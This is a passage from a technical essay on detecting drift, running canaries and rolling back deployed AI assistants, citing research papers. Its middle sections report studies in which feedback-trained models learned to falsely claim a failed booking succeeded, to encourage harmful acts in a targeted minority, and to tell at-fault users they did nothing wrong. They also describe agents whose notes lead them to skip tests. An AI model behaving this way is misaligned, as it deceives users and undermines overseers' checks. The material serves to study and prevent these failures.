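worse than the original. That is still a lot, but the company knows the figure in advance and can reduce it by setting stricter bridge tests. Replacing the reference after every release would bring back the original problem. The sum also holds only while the measure and the mix of tasks remain the same.

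Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation that contained no AI system, using 3,000 series of ten imaginary updates, about half of them harmful. When the evaluator overstated the updates' benefit by 25 points, a rule that used its scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series, and the corrected rule accepted none. When the evaluator overstated the benefit by 10 points or less, neither rule accepted any harmful updates. But in another run, the evaluator overstated the benefit by 25 points in the tests and by only 5 in the sample used to check it, and the corrected rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series. A company whose human graders see only easy conversations could underestimate its evaluator's error in the same way without realising.

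The larger practical difficulty is the amount of testing. The framework limits the total chance of error over an endless series of updates, so each update faces a stricter test than the last. In Lonkar's example with three measures, approving a hundredth update that clears the threshold by 10 points takes about 46,000 ordinary comparisons and 186,000 double-scored ones for each measure. A loop like Cursor's would reach its hundredth update in three weeks, and no team of graders could do that much work in the five hours between updates.

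With a margin of 0.5 points, a version exactly as good as the reference clears the threshold by only 0.5 points. The number of comparisons required grows with the inverse square of that gap, so it would be 400 times as large, or about 93 million per measure. Lonkar admits that the method is conservative and suggests more efficient statistics. Until someone develops them for this purpose, the full procedure suits a monthly release with generous margins. The fixed reference and fresh tasks are useful however often versions are released.

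### Manipulation learned from feedback

A frozen reference helps only if the company measures the behaviour that is changing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a learning loop can harm a small group of users while the usual test results look normal.

Researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely before the next round began. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A travel company's assistant could learn the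 same thing from its customers.

In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If one in fifty of the minority's conversations concerned such things, only 1 in 2,500 of all conversations would contain a harmful answer.

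The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to talk people out of travelling, with remarks about the weather at their destination.

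The study used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so it can't show how common such users are or how strongly real ones would affect a model. It does show what training can do to a model if such users exist. Results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were similar.

Two years later, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the model can't identify which users want approval. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVER, a method for making chatbots more empathetic that uses a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In RLVER's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50%. They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault.

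The model lowered its standard for approving of posters, whether or not they were at fault, but it could still tell the two groups apart as well as before. For every 10 percentage points more of approval-seekers in training, the share of at-fault posters it told they had done nothing wrong rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. With no approval-seekers, that share stayed at its starting rate of about 34%. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong hardly helped, as approval of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with that request and 13 points without it.

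When users' goals were visible during training, the result was closer to that of the 2024 study. The model approved of at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This suggests that an assistant with memory could be more likely to target users who want reassurance, since its notes may show who they are. An assistant without memory could become too approving of everyone.

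Standard sycophancy tests missed most of the change here too. Zhang and colleagues found it by separating posters who were at fault from those who were not, and by including requests for honesty. A company could run the same kind of test on every checkpoint, but it would need to compare each one with a frozen reference to see the trend, because the rate can rise slowly. With 50% approval-seekers, it rose from 34% to between 40% and 42% over the first 30 training steps, or 0.2 to 0.3 points per step.

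These results also came from simulated users and a small model. The researchers then examined publicly released empathetic models, and five of the six usable ones were more likely than the models they were built from to approve of at-fault posters who asked for honesty. But the empathetic models also differ from the originals in other ways, and one of the two that the researchers had predicted would show the effect did not clearly do so. Still, the researchers recommend a precaution that takes little effort, which is to record the mix of users behind the reward as carefully as the reward itself.

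### Agents that rewrite their own memory or prompts

An agent can also learn from its users by writing notes or editing its own instructions, without any change to its weights. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests, sees one fail for an unrelated reason and notes that the tests are unreliable. The next day it reads the note and skips them. It never sees them pass, and every session without an obvious problem seems to confirm the note. Lonkar warns of such self-confirming loops when one agent proposes, evaluates and approves its own changes using the same evidence.

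Feedback can have the same effect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could, even by accident, teach an assistant with memory to behave harmfully with them alone. Its behaviour with everyone else would stay the same, so comparing average behaviour would not reveal the problem.

It is harder to establish how quickly such agents drift in practice. Lonkar's simulation included no real agent, and the paper calls for a study that follows one through repeated changes to its prompts or tools. It also cites Lin and colleagues, who treat writing useful updates and benefiting from them as separate abilities. An agent may therefore write sensible-looking notes and perform no better with them, so a company should measure how the notes affect performance instead of judging them by how they read.

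A canary release alone is a poor way to detect drift, because after a month every user's agent has a different memory. A random canary can show whether a new rule for writing notes causes more trouble on average, but only if it runs long enough for notes to accumulate. To measure drift, engineers can give the same test tasks to three copies of an agent: one with its current memory, one with its memory from a month ago, and one with none. The model is the same in all three, so a consistent difference comes from the memory. For example, if a coding agent's recent notes had led it to skip tests, only the copy with the current notes would skip them. Repeating this for a random sample of consenting users would show whether agents in general are drifting or only a few have gone wrong.

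It would be impractical to put every note through a statistical test with tens of thousands of tasks. Lonkar proposes sorting changes by risk beforehand. An agent might reword its own notes freely, but changes to how it retrieves memories or plans its work would need more testing. Changes to its access to sensitive data or payments would need a person's approval. The company should enforce that approval requirement outside the agent's memory and prompt, because an agent that can rewrite its instructions can also rewrite any rule they contain.

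## Telling a change in the users from a change in the model

A population shift can make an assistant's figures worse while its model stays exactly the same. Take an assistant that gives a harmful answer in 1% of conversations with general users and in 4% of conversations with people who want health advice. At first 90% of conversations are with general users, so the overall rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 4% = 1.3%.

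Then a newspaper recommends the assistant for medical questions, and health-advice seekers grow to 40% of conversations. The rate becomes

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 4% = 2.2%.

In a service with a million conversations a day, the daily number of harmful conversations has risen from 13,000 to 22,000. Rolling back to last month's version would leave the rate at 2.2% if that version treats each group of users the same way as the latest release does. An engineer who sees only the total may still blame the release and roll it back.

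### Reweighting by group

Engineers can separate the two causes by calculating what the overall harm rate would be if the mix of users had not changed. They take today's harm rate in each user group and weight it by the group's old share.

| What has changed | General users | Health-advice seekers | Health-advice share | Overall rate | Rate with the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 4% | 10% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
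| The users | 1% | 4% | 40% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| The model | 2% | 4% | 10% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Both | 1% | 3% | 40% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The second and third rows have the same overall rate, but the model has become worse only in the third. The fourth row is the most misleading, because the overall rate rises from 1.3% to 1.8% even though the model is safer. The new version improved the health advice, but more people asked for that advice at the same time. Rolling the new version back would raise the rate to 2.2%.

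Splitting users into groups leaves fewer conversations in each. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% among health-advice seekers takes about 7,400 of their conversations in each version, by the formula used earlier for refusals. A 1% canary would need a week to collect that many with the original mix.

The groups can also be too broad. If health questions move from coughs to chemotherapy, the rate among health-advice seekers might rise from 4% to 6% with no change in the model, and reweighting would make it look as if the model had got worse. A good way to check is to run the old version on a sample of today's questions. If it does just as badly, the questions have probably become harder.

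### Why a comparison needs an absolute limit beside it

In the example, a concurrent control would rise to 2.2% along with the canary. The difference between them would correctly stay at zero, because the new version did not cause the rise. But a trigger based only on that difference would never go off, even though 9,000 more conversations a day would end in a harmful answer.

The company therefore also needs a limit that does not depend on the control. With a limit of 1.5% on the overall rate, an alarm would go off once health-advice seekers made up more than a sixth of conversations. A separate limit for each group is useful too, because a small group can receive terrible answers without changing the overall rate much. A 5% limit for health-advice seekers would not have set off an alarm here, since their rate stayed at 4%.

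When new users push the overall harm rate over its limit, the company has to change how the assistant serves them. It could send health questions to a more careful model, or stop the assistant from recommending doses. If either change halved the harm rate among people seeking health advice, the overall rate would fall to 1.4% with the new mix of users.

### Data faults that look like new users

A third possibility is that neither the users nor the model has changed, but the system records the users wrongly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service whose model uses listening activity to predict which subscribers will leave. If people really listen less, more of them will leave. But if the software fails to match some users with their listening records and enters zero for them, the data look much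 the same even though nobody has lost interest.

Reweighting works when behaviour has changed but misleads when records have failed to match. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. When behaviour had changed, reweighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that the score had stayed the same. When records had failed to match, reweighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated active listeners with missing records as people who had stopped listening.

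Leest and colleagues' remedy starts with a log of how each piece of data was produced, including whether each match succeeded. Engineers reproduce the fault on older data with known outcomes, then reweight using only the data that the fault did not affect. In the music example with missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was about 3 percentage points with this method, compared with 5 for ordinary reweighting and 13 for assuming no change. Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and, in most tests, assumed that the engineers knew about all of them, so real incidents would probably be harder.

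The size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In one simulated week, many subscribers could not be matched to their user profiles, but fixing this would have helped the model little. A changed code for payment methods did more damage. An equivalent fault in an assistant might be a user profile that fails to load, making a child's account look like an adult's. Retraining on such data would teach the model something false about its users.

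### Detecting harmful shifts when evidence is scarce

Most changes in users do no harm, so an alarm for every one of them would be useless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes a sequential test that raises an alarm only when a shift clearly increases the risk, defined as the model's average error or any other loss the operator chooses.

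1. Before release, engineers measure the risk on a labelled sample and calculate an upper bound, U, which the true risk is unlikely to exceed.
2. They choose a tolerance, ε, for how much worse the model may become.
3. As labels arrive from real use, the software keeps updating a lower bound, L, on the risk since release.
4. It raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

If an assistant's error rate before release was at most 2.3% and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once engineers can be confident that the live rate is above 2.8%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. The company can also replace this threshold, U + ε, with a fixed number, which gives the absolute limit described above.

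In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and gave them to a model trained on clean ones. Of these distortions, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down consistently and seriously hurt the model's performance. That distortion looks the mildest to a person, so engineers who judged the distortions by eye would have worried about the wrong ones.

The test can use late labels, but it can't raise an alarm before they arrive. If it takes 30 days to learn whether advice was good, a harmful shift will go undetected for at least 30 days. The version of the test that allows for gradual change is also slow because it tracks the average risk since release. If an assistant has a 1% harm rate for 200 days and then jumps to 3%, its running average will take another 67 days to reach 1.5%, even if the company learns every outcome immediately.

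A company can avoid this by starting a new test every day, but the guarantee is then weaker. With an error rate of 1% per test, false alarms come at least 100 days apart on average, whereas a single test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a detection delay that shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

#### Adding machine-made labels

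People can grade only a few conversations, while a language model can grade thousands less reliably. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two:

estimated rate = judge's rate on ungraded conversations + (people's rate − judge's rate on the conversations both graded).

Suppose the judge flags harm in 3.0% of 15,000 conversations. In a separate sample of 1,000 scored by both people and the judge, people find harm in 4.0% and the judge flags 3.2%. The judge's rate is 0.8 percentage points too low in that sample, so the corrected estimate for the 15,000 is 3.8%. Lonkar's framework for self-updating agents uses a double-scored sample similarly, and in both cases the sample has to be representative of current use.

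Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model answering benchmark questions. From step 200 onwards they added questions it could not answer, and its average error since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with one human-made label and 15 machine-labelled answers per step, compared with 530 with the human-made labels alone. When they used GPT-4.1, a better judge, to label the answers, the alarm came at step 450 on average, so most of the delay remained. By default, the experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is too high for an alarm that withdraws a product automatically.

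#### Doing without labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method for cases where no labels are available. The model's last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. D3M samples several of them and records how much the one that differs most from the model's usual predictions disagrees with them. It raises an alarm if the disagreement on new data is higher than almost all the values recorded on familiar data.

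On hospital records, a model that predicted deaths lost little accuracy with patients from later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. But D3M was unreliable with small samples. On heart-disease data from several hospitals, it detected a real decline 25% of the time with 20 patients and 69% with 50, and results varied widely between runs.

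D3M can detect a problem only if the inputs change. If a medical guideline changes while patients ask the same questions, the sampled models will agree as much as before, but they will all be wrong. Detecting this kind of concept drift requires new evidence about the right answers, such as a specialist's review or a comparison with the new guideline.

### How a model can change its own users

Users can change because of the model as well as for outside reasons. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer may fail to repay a loan. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and the prediction more likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such effects as common whenever predictions concern people, and notes that the altered data then go into the next round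 of training.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. A company that retrains repeatedly fits each new model to the distribution that the previous one produced:

θ_new = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_old).

An assistant's user mix shows how this can play out. Suppose the company trains each version on the questions its users ask, so more health questions lead to better health answers, which attract more people with health questions. As a rough model, let

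next health share = 10% + 0.75 × current health share.

The share rises from 10% to 17.5%, then 23.1%, then 27.3%, and eventually settles at 40%. This is the same mix as in the opening example, but without a newspaper's involvement. If the multiplier were 1 or more, the share would keep growing until something else stopped it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the population, and if the loss is suitably curved, with a single lowest point. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. They call the point where it settles *performatively stable*, because retraining there returns the same model.

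A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Nor does the most accurate model necessarily leave people alone, as a small example from the paper shows. Imagine an event that would happen 70% of the time if nobody predicted it, and whose probability moves a quarter of the way with the prediction, so that

probability = 0.70 + 0.25 × (prediction − 0.50).

Repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 76.7%, which then matches the event's actual probability. But a prediction of 90% raises that probability to 80% and has a lower average squared error (0.170 against 0.179), because an event is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%. The model can therefore achieve a lower error by influencing the event than by forecasting it accurately.

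Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning* a pattern from *steering* people towards one. They call a platform's ability to steer its participants *performative power*. The simulated therapist that encouraged a minority of its users was clearly adapting to people for reward. With real users, it would be hard to tell from the reward alone whether a model had learned what they wanted or changed what they wanted.

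If users are assigned to the canary at random and the share of health questions rises there but not in the control, the new version is probably the cause. Suppose health questions reach 20% in the canary and stay at 10% in the control, and the overall harm rates are 1.6% and 1.3%. Reweighting both groups to the same current topic mix would remove that difference and hide the new version's effect. Engineers should therefore group users by what they did before the rollout, and treat any later change in what they ask as a possible effect of the new version.

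The theory also may not hold after a rollback, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times always produces the same population. People who have spent months getting medical advice from an assistant may not return to their earlier habits when the old model is restored. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes methods that try to predict how users will change before a model is deployed, which would avoid some of this problem if the forecasts were accurate enough.

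### Testing the choice between retraining, alerting and rolling back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, by Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, tested a policy called RAR that chooses among retraining, alerting and rolling back once a model has become worse. The researchers ran it on long sequences of examples, or streams, with a small decision tree as the model. In most tests, the correct answer to each example became available 800 examples later.

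#### How RAR decides

RAR retrains only if three conditions, called gates, hold at once.

- A statistical detector has reported drift.
- At least 70% of the examples in the planned training window have labels.
- The current model has lost a set amount of accuracy since before the drift, with a default of 5 percentage points.

If the detector reports drift but another gate fails, RAR alerts a person, keeps the current model and watches more closely.

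A retrained model then goes through a canary with two stages. It first handles 20% of the examples until 300 of them have labels. Then it handles all of them until another 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions that nobody uses. To replace the old model for good, it has to win clearly enough on the examples that exactly one of the two got right:

z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(all such examples) ≥ 1.

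If the new model wins 60 to 45, z is 1.46 and the new model stays. If it wins only 50 to 45, z is 0.51 and the old model returns.

During the canary, RAR rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if the incoming data is corrupt (values are missing, frozen or far outside their usual range), or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. The last check sets an absolute limit because a bad new model can still beat an old one that drift has ruined. RAR also rolls back if labels stop arriving for too long.

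How long RAR blocks retraining depends on the cause. After corrupt data, it blocks all retraining for up to 5,000 examples, but lifts the block early once 200 examples in a row are clean. After a model fails on quality, the block lasts 1,500 examples, but a severe fall in accuracy can override it if the data are clean and enough labels have arrived.

#### Thirteen streams and six rivals

Eight of the streams were real, including electricity prices, airline delays and insect sensor readings. The other five were real data with added drift or corruption. The six comparison policies were to do nothing, retrain on a fixed schedule, retrain and release whenever a detector reported drift, do the same after weighing the cost, use a canary with rollback but no gates, and only raise alerts.

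Each correct prediction earned one point, and the penalty for a retrain was measured in mistakes. An alert carried a twentieth of the retrain penalty, and a rollback carried a fifth. When the penalty for a retrain was no more than one mistake, retraining on schedule or at every detected drift ranked first on every stream except one without drift, where several policies that never needed to retrain tied. RAR did not clearly beat all four non-trivial baselines on any stream.

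RAR did better when retraining was expensive. Within a clear range of costs, it beat doing nothing, scheduled retraining and detector-triggered retraining on four streams.

| Stream | Cost of a retrain, in mistakes, at which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|
| Corrupt data followed by real drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

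Below each range it was better to retrain more readily, and above it to leave the model unchanged. Only the forest stream consisted entirely of real data. On most of these streams, RAR also retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the detector-triggered policy before the drift the researchers introduced.

#### Why removing the canary helped

The result that counts most against staged rollout came from switching off RAR's canary, and with it every rollback. When the score counted each retrain as one mistake, this raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the stream without drift. On the forest stream, RAR retrained 99 times without the canary and about 61 times with it. The researchers attribute the result mainly to the canary rejecting useful models and preventing retrains.

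Delayed labels make both problems worse, because RAR has to wait for them three times. It needs 2,690 examples to collect its training data, 2,300 for the first canary stage and 1,400 for the second, or 6,390 in all. Of these, 2,400 pass while RAR waits for labels. During the first canary stage, the outdated model still handles 80% of the work.

On one stream, the right answers changed every 2,253 examples, so nearly three changes could occur before RAR finished adapting to the first. On an insect stream whose changes were at least 25,497 examples apart, RAR had time to adapt and beat detector-triggered retraining. Delay was only part of the explanation, since removing it raised RAR's average score on a group of four streams but lowered it on a group of two.

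#### When disagreement is a good sign

Under concept drift, strong disagreement with the old model is a bad trigger for rolling back a new one while labels are missing. If the right answer flips from yes to no, a model that has learned the change will disagree with the outdated one on almost every affected example, so the trigger would remove the models that had adapted.

RAR therefore rolls back on disagreement only if the new model gives the same answer to everything while the old model's answers still vary. A similar check for an assistant could catch a version that refuses every request or repeats the same paragraph. But if an assistant's answers about a tax allowance change after a new budget, someone has to look up the allowance before deciding which version is wrong.

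#### Subtle corruption

The researchers also corrupted airline data in two ways. When they replaced values at random, RAR's data check caught 99.9% of the bad examples. When they changed the units of some values and removed a few others, keeping each change small to evade the check, it caught 0.5%.

The canary was meant to be a second line of defence, and in 22 of 30 runs it triggered a rollback for poor quality after the corruption began. Even so, RAR finished with about 302,000 points, compared with 327,000 for detector-triggered retraining and 325,000 for scheduled retraining, neither of which used rollback. It scored lower than both in all 30 runs. Because of its gates, RAR retrained on fewer labelled examples than they did, and the decision tree handled flight numbers poorly.

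The separate block for corrupt data also had mixed results. In the planned test, it made no measurable difference to accuracy compared with one fixed waiting period. The researchers then designed another stream to make RAR's early release matter, with real drift soon after corruption. In that stream, the fixed wait blocked retraining in all 30 runs, while RAR's early release allowed it, and RAR's accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher.

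### How far this carries over to language models

The 11-of-13 result is weak evidence against using a canary for an assistant. The study counted every mistake equally, so a model that made ten trivial errors scored worse than one that made a single disastrous error, the kind a canary for an assistant is largely meant to prevent. The models were also small classifiers working on tables of data, the canary was simulated, and a tree takes far less effort to retrain than a language model. RAR's result against detector-triggered retraining also reversed on one of the five streams that the researchers repeated with another kind of small classifier.

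The cost ranges don't transfer either, because the value of a retrain depends on how much use the model gets before the next change. The study's cost-aware rival used a rule that a company can adapt:

retrain if accuracy lost × predictions before the next change ≥ cost of retraining, in mistakes.

Suppose retraining an assistant is worth the expense if it prevents more than 50,000 mistakes. If the assistant's accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points and it will handle 30 million conversations before the next change, retraining could prevent up to 600,000 mistakes and is worth doing. If the next change is only two days and 2 million conversations away, retraining could prevent at most 40,000, which is too few. The rule assumes that retraining restores all the lost accuracy immediately, and it should never be used to trade serious harm against computing costs.

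The calculation of delay probably does carry over. If it takes two weeks to learn whether an answer was good, a company that waits for this evidence before training and again in each of two canary stages will wait six weeks in total. For facts that change quickly, it would do better to update the documents the assistant consults, which needs no retraining. The objection to using disagreement as a trigger also applies to any model, because it depends only on the right answer having changed.

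There is less evidence about detecting harmful shifts in language models. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model on benchmark questions with definite answers, but real conversations often have several good answers, and harmful answers may be rare. D3M needs access to the model's last layer. A business that rents its model doesn't have that access, so it will have to rely on graded samples and fixed prompts.

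### Choosing a response

Engineers should check the data first, because corrupt data makes a canary result unreliable and retraining on it can make things worse. They can then run fixed prompts to see whether the model still behaves as it did, compare the new version with a concurrent control to see whether it caused the change, and compare rates within groups to see whether the users have changed. If people may be suffering serious harm, the company should restrict the risky use before it finishes this investigation. The person who reviews an unclear case should be able to order any of the responses below.

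| What the company observes | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The new version does worse than the control in the same groups of users | The new version | Roll back |
| The canary and control get worse together, but rates within groups and on fixed prompts stay the same | More users with risky requests | Restrict the risky use or add safeguards for it |
| Both versions give answers that used to be right and are now wrong | Concept drift | Restrict the topic, then retrain or update the documents once the new answers have been verified |
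| Both versions suddenly do worse on fixed prompts whose right answers haven't changed | A shared component, or a model that the provider has replaced | A person's review, then restore the component or change model |
| Input data are missing, frozen or in the wrong units | A data fault | Stop retraining, repair the data and roll back any version trained on them |
| Canary users make increasingly risky requests, while control users do not | The new version is changing its users | Stop the rollout, roll back and have a person review the affected conversations |
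| The versions disagree, and nobody knows which is right | Unknown | A person's review of a sample, with no automatic rollback |
| Harm exceeds the absolute limit, and no comparison explains it | Unknown | Restrict the use at once, then a person's review |

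## Carrying out a rollback

The order of steps in a rollback matters because an AI system can keep learning from a faulty version while engineers are still removing it. Rolling back an assistant with memory takes seven steps.

1. *Stop further exposure.* Engineers cancel any planned expansion, so nobody else gets the faulty version. This is easy to reverse, so they don't need to be sure of the fault first.
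2. *Stop learning and memory writes.* They pause training on live conversations and stop the assistant from saving new notes, though it can still read old ones. A loop as fast as Composer's could otherwise produce two more checkpoints overnight from the faulty version's conversations.
3. *Move traffic.* New conversations go to the old version, if it is still running.
4. *Restore the recorded state.* The two versions usually share some parts, such as memory, tools and the document index, and moving traffic does not change these back. Engineers restore them from the release record. If the old version is no longer running, they have to rebuild it before they can move any traffic.
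5. *Check that behaviour has returned.* They run the fixed prompts through the real product and replay the conversations that revealed the fault.
6. *Hold further changes.* Until someone has found the cause, another release could bring it back or hide it.
7. *Tell users.* The notice should give the dates, describe the fault, and explain what has happened to their conversations and saved notes.

The fifth step needs to check the quality of the model's output as well as whether the service is running. Underwood, who leads reliability at Anthropic, argues in the Google Prodcast episode *The One with AI and Todd Underwood* that output quality is the only service level objective that counts. For example, if a fraud detector labels every payment as fraud, it is still running, but the shop that uses it can't take any money.

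### Rolling back or releasing a fix

Google's teams roll back a faulty release first and investigate afterwards. Engineers are often tempted to roll forward instead, which means keeping the new version and adding a quick repair. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains why Google generally advises against this. An engineer who writes a repair while managers demand progress is likely to make mistakes, and even a repair that works may expose other faults. The teams don't treat a request to roll back as an attack on the people who wrote the code.

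This advice probably applies even more strongly to prompts, whose effects are harder to predict than those of ordinary code. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, for example, had passed several weeks of internal testing. But rolling forward is better when the old version has the same fault, or when going back would expose users to something worse.

Between doing nothing and restoring everything, a company has several quicker measures.

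| Measure | What it leaves in place | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | The weights, and any habit the model learned in training | To reduce a fault while engineers prepare a full rollback |
| Disabled feature | The fault itself, and any other route to the feature | When the harm is serious and comes from one feature |
| Routing some requests to an older model | The newer prompt, memory and tools, which may not suit the older model | When the fault affects one kind of request |
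| Full restoration | Anything the faulty version did outside the system | When the fault is widespread or its cause is unknown |

In April 2025, OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt the night before it began the full rollback. Patching first is sensible, as long as the company doesn't skip the rollback because the patch has reduced complaints.

How well disabling a feature works depends on whether the company has identified every way to reach it. In January 2026, after the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate pictures for free in the separate Grok app. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was "a blunt instrument" and that charging for a month's subscription would not stop such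 images.

### What makes going back slow or unsafe

#### Hardware for two models

*A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, written by Google engineers and published by O'Reilly, notes that rollback is very fast during a gradual release because the old model is still running. But keeping an old large language model running takes a lot of expensive hardware. Suppose an assistant needs 1,000 servers at its busiest hour, and the company has 1,100. The company can load the old model on the 100 spare servers, move a tenth of the traffic to them, and then do the same with the 100 servers this frees. If each batch takes 20 minutes, all ten take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

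If the old model needs 1,500 servers for the same traffic, the company can't return everyone to it. When OpenAI brought back some older models in August 2025, it offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its Pro plan. Altman explained that it "costs a lot of GPUs" (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

#### Memory in a newer format

Suppose the old version saves "allergic to penicillin" as a plain sentence. The new version adds a status field and marks the allergy as ruled out after a test. After a rollback, the old version may read the sentence, ignore the field and treat the user as allergic.

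Hilton describes a three-step release that avoids this problem in databases, and it would work for memory too. The company first releases a version identical to the old one except that it can also read the new format. It then converts the stored notes, and finally releases the version with the new features. If the company then has to roll back, it returns to a version that can read the converted notes. Engineers should also test what the assistant does with a converted note, because a language model can load the note without an error and still misinterpret it.

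#### Conversations in progress

If the company moves a conversation to the old version halfway through, the faulty version's replies are still in it. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so the old version may keep flattering the user or repeat a false claim. Engineers can hide the faulty replies from the model, though it then loses some context, or ask the user to start again. An agent in the middle of a task should reach a safe stopping point before the switch, and the rollback will not cancel any booking it has already made.

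#### Lost security fixes

An old version lacks every repair that engineers have made since. If the new version fixed a flaw that let attackers take control of the assistant through hidden text on a web page, a rollback brings the flaw back, and attackers may have read about it in the release notes. The company can avoid this by adding each security repair to the old version too. It then has to test the repaired version, because that is what users will get.

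#### Different users

The assistant from the previous section gave a harmful answer in 1% of general conversations and 4% of conversations about health. Suppose a new version has rates of 1.5% and 3%. When 10% of conversations are about health, the old version's overall rate is 1.3% and the new one's is

0.90 × 1.5% + 0.10 × 3% = 1.65%,

so a rollback reduces harm. When health conversations reach 40%, the old version's rate is 2.2% and the new one's is 2.1%, so the same rollback increases it. Before moving everyone, engineers should therefore check the old version's current rate, using a hold-back group or a replay of this week's conversations.

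#### Switching back and forth

If software rolls back a version when a metric worsens and releases it again when the metric recovers, the cycle can repeat indefinitely, because the rollback causes the recovery. Each switch changes the assistant's manner and may leave notes in two formats. Software should therefore be allowed to roll back a version, but only people should be able to release it again.

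#### Versions that no longer exist

A company that rents its model may be unable to roll back because the provider has retired the old version. One version of GPT-5.1 has the date November 13, 2025 in its name, and GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT four months later, on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API customers have until April 1, 2027. OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns adds that versions a customer has fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes, end on the same day as the underlying model. Providers rarely delete retired models, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026), but a customer cannot use the provider's stored copy during an incident. The customer should write each shutdown date in its release record and test a replacement well before then.

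### Who decides, and why to rehearse

The O'Reilly guide describes waiting for a person to roll back a bad model as second best. This is right during a canary, because the old version is still running for most users. Software can therefore cancel the expansion, pause learning and memory writes, and send the canary's traffic back to the old version as soon as a reliable trigger goes off.

After a full release, software can still take the first two steps, but a person should decide whether to move everyone back to the old version. That person has to know which security fixes the rollback would undo, whether the old version can read the current notes, and how it performs with current users. The engineer on call should have the authority to order the rollback, with advice from the security team. A product manager who has spent months on the new version should be able to object to the rollback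 but not veto it. A person should also decide what to do with the faulty version's notes, since deleting them all could erase the record of a real allergy. A person should also approve what the company tells users.

Teams should practise this procedure before they need it in an emergency. Hilton advises any team that has not rolled back for a few weeks to do so on purpose, while the new version is working well. If the rehearsal fails, the team returns to the new version and repairs the procedure. The O'Reilly guide reports that many large outages at Google came from releasing models that were worse or in an incompatible format. Teams then developed and practised rollback procedures, and in later incidents engineers dealt with bad models within the hour. In another outage, newer models did not work with older serving software, which also slowed the rollback. Google now encourages automatic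 compatibility checks before both releases and rollbacks.

Qin and colleagues included such a check in their simulated robots, testing before each upgrade whether the robot could still recover and roll back afterwards. Even so, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade. Simple arithmetic shows how a careful company could get a similar figure. If each of the eight entries in a release record restores correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, all eight do so only

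0.97^8 ≈ 78%

of the time.

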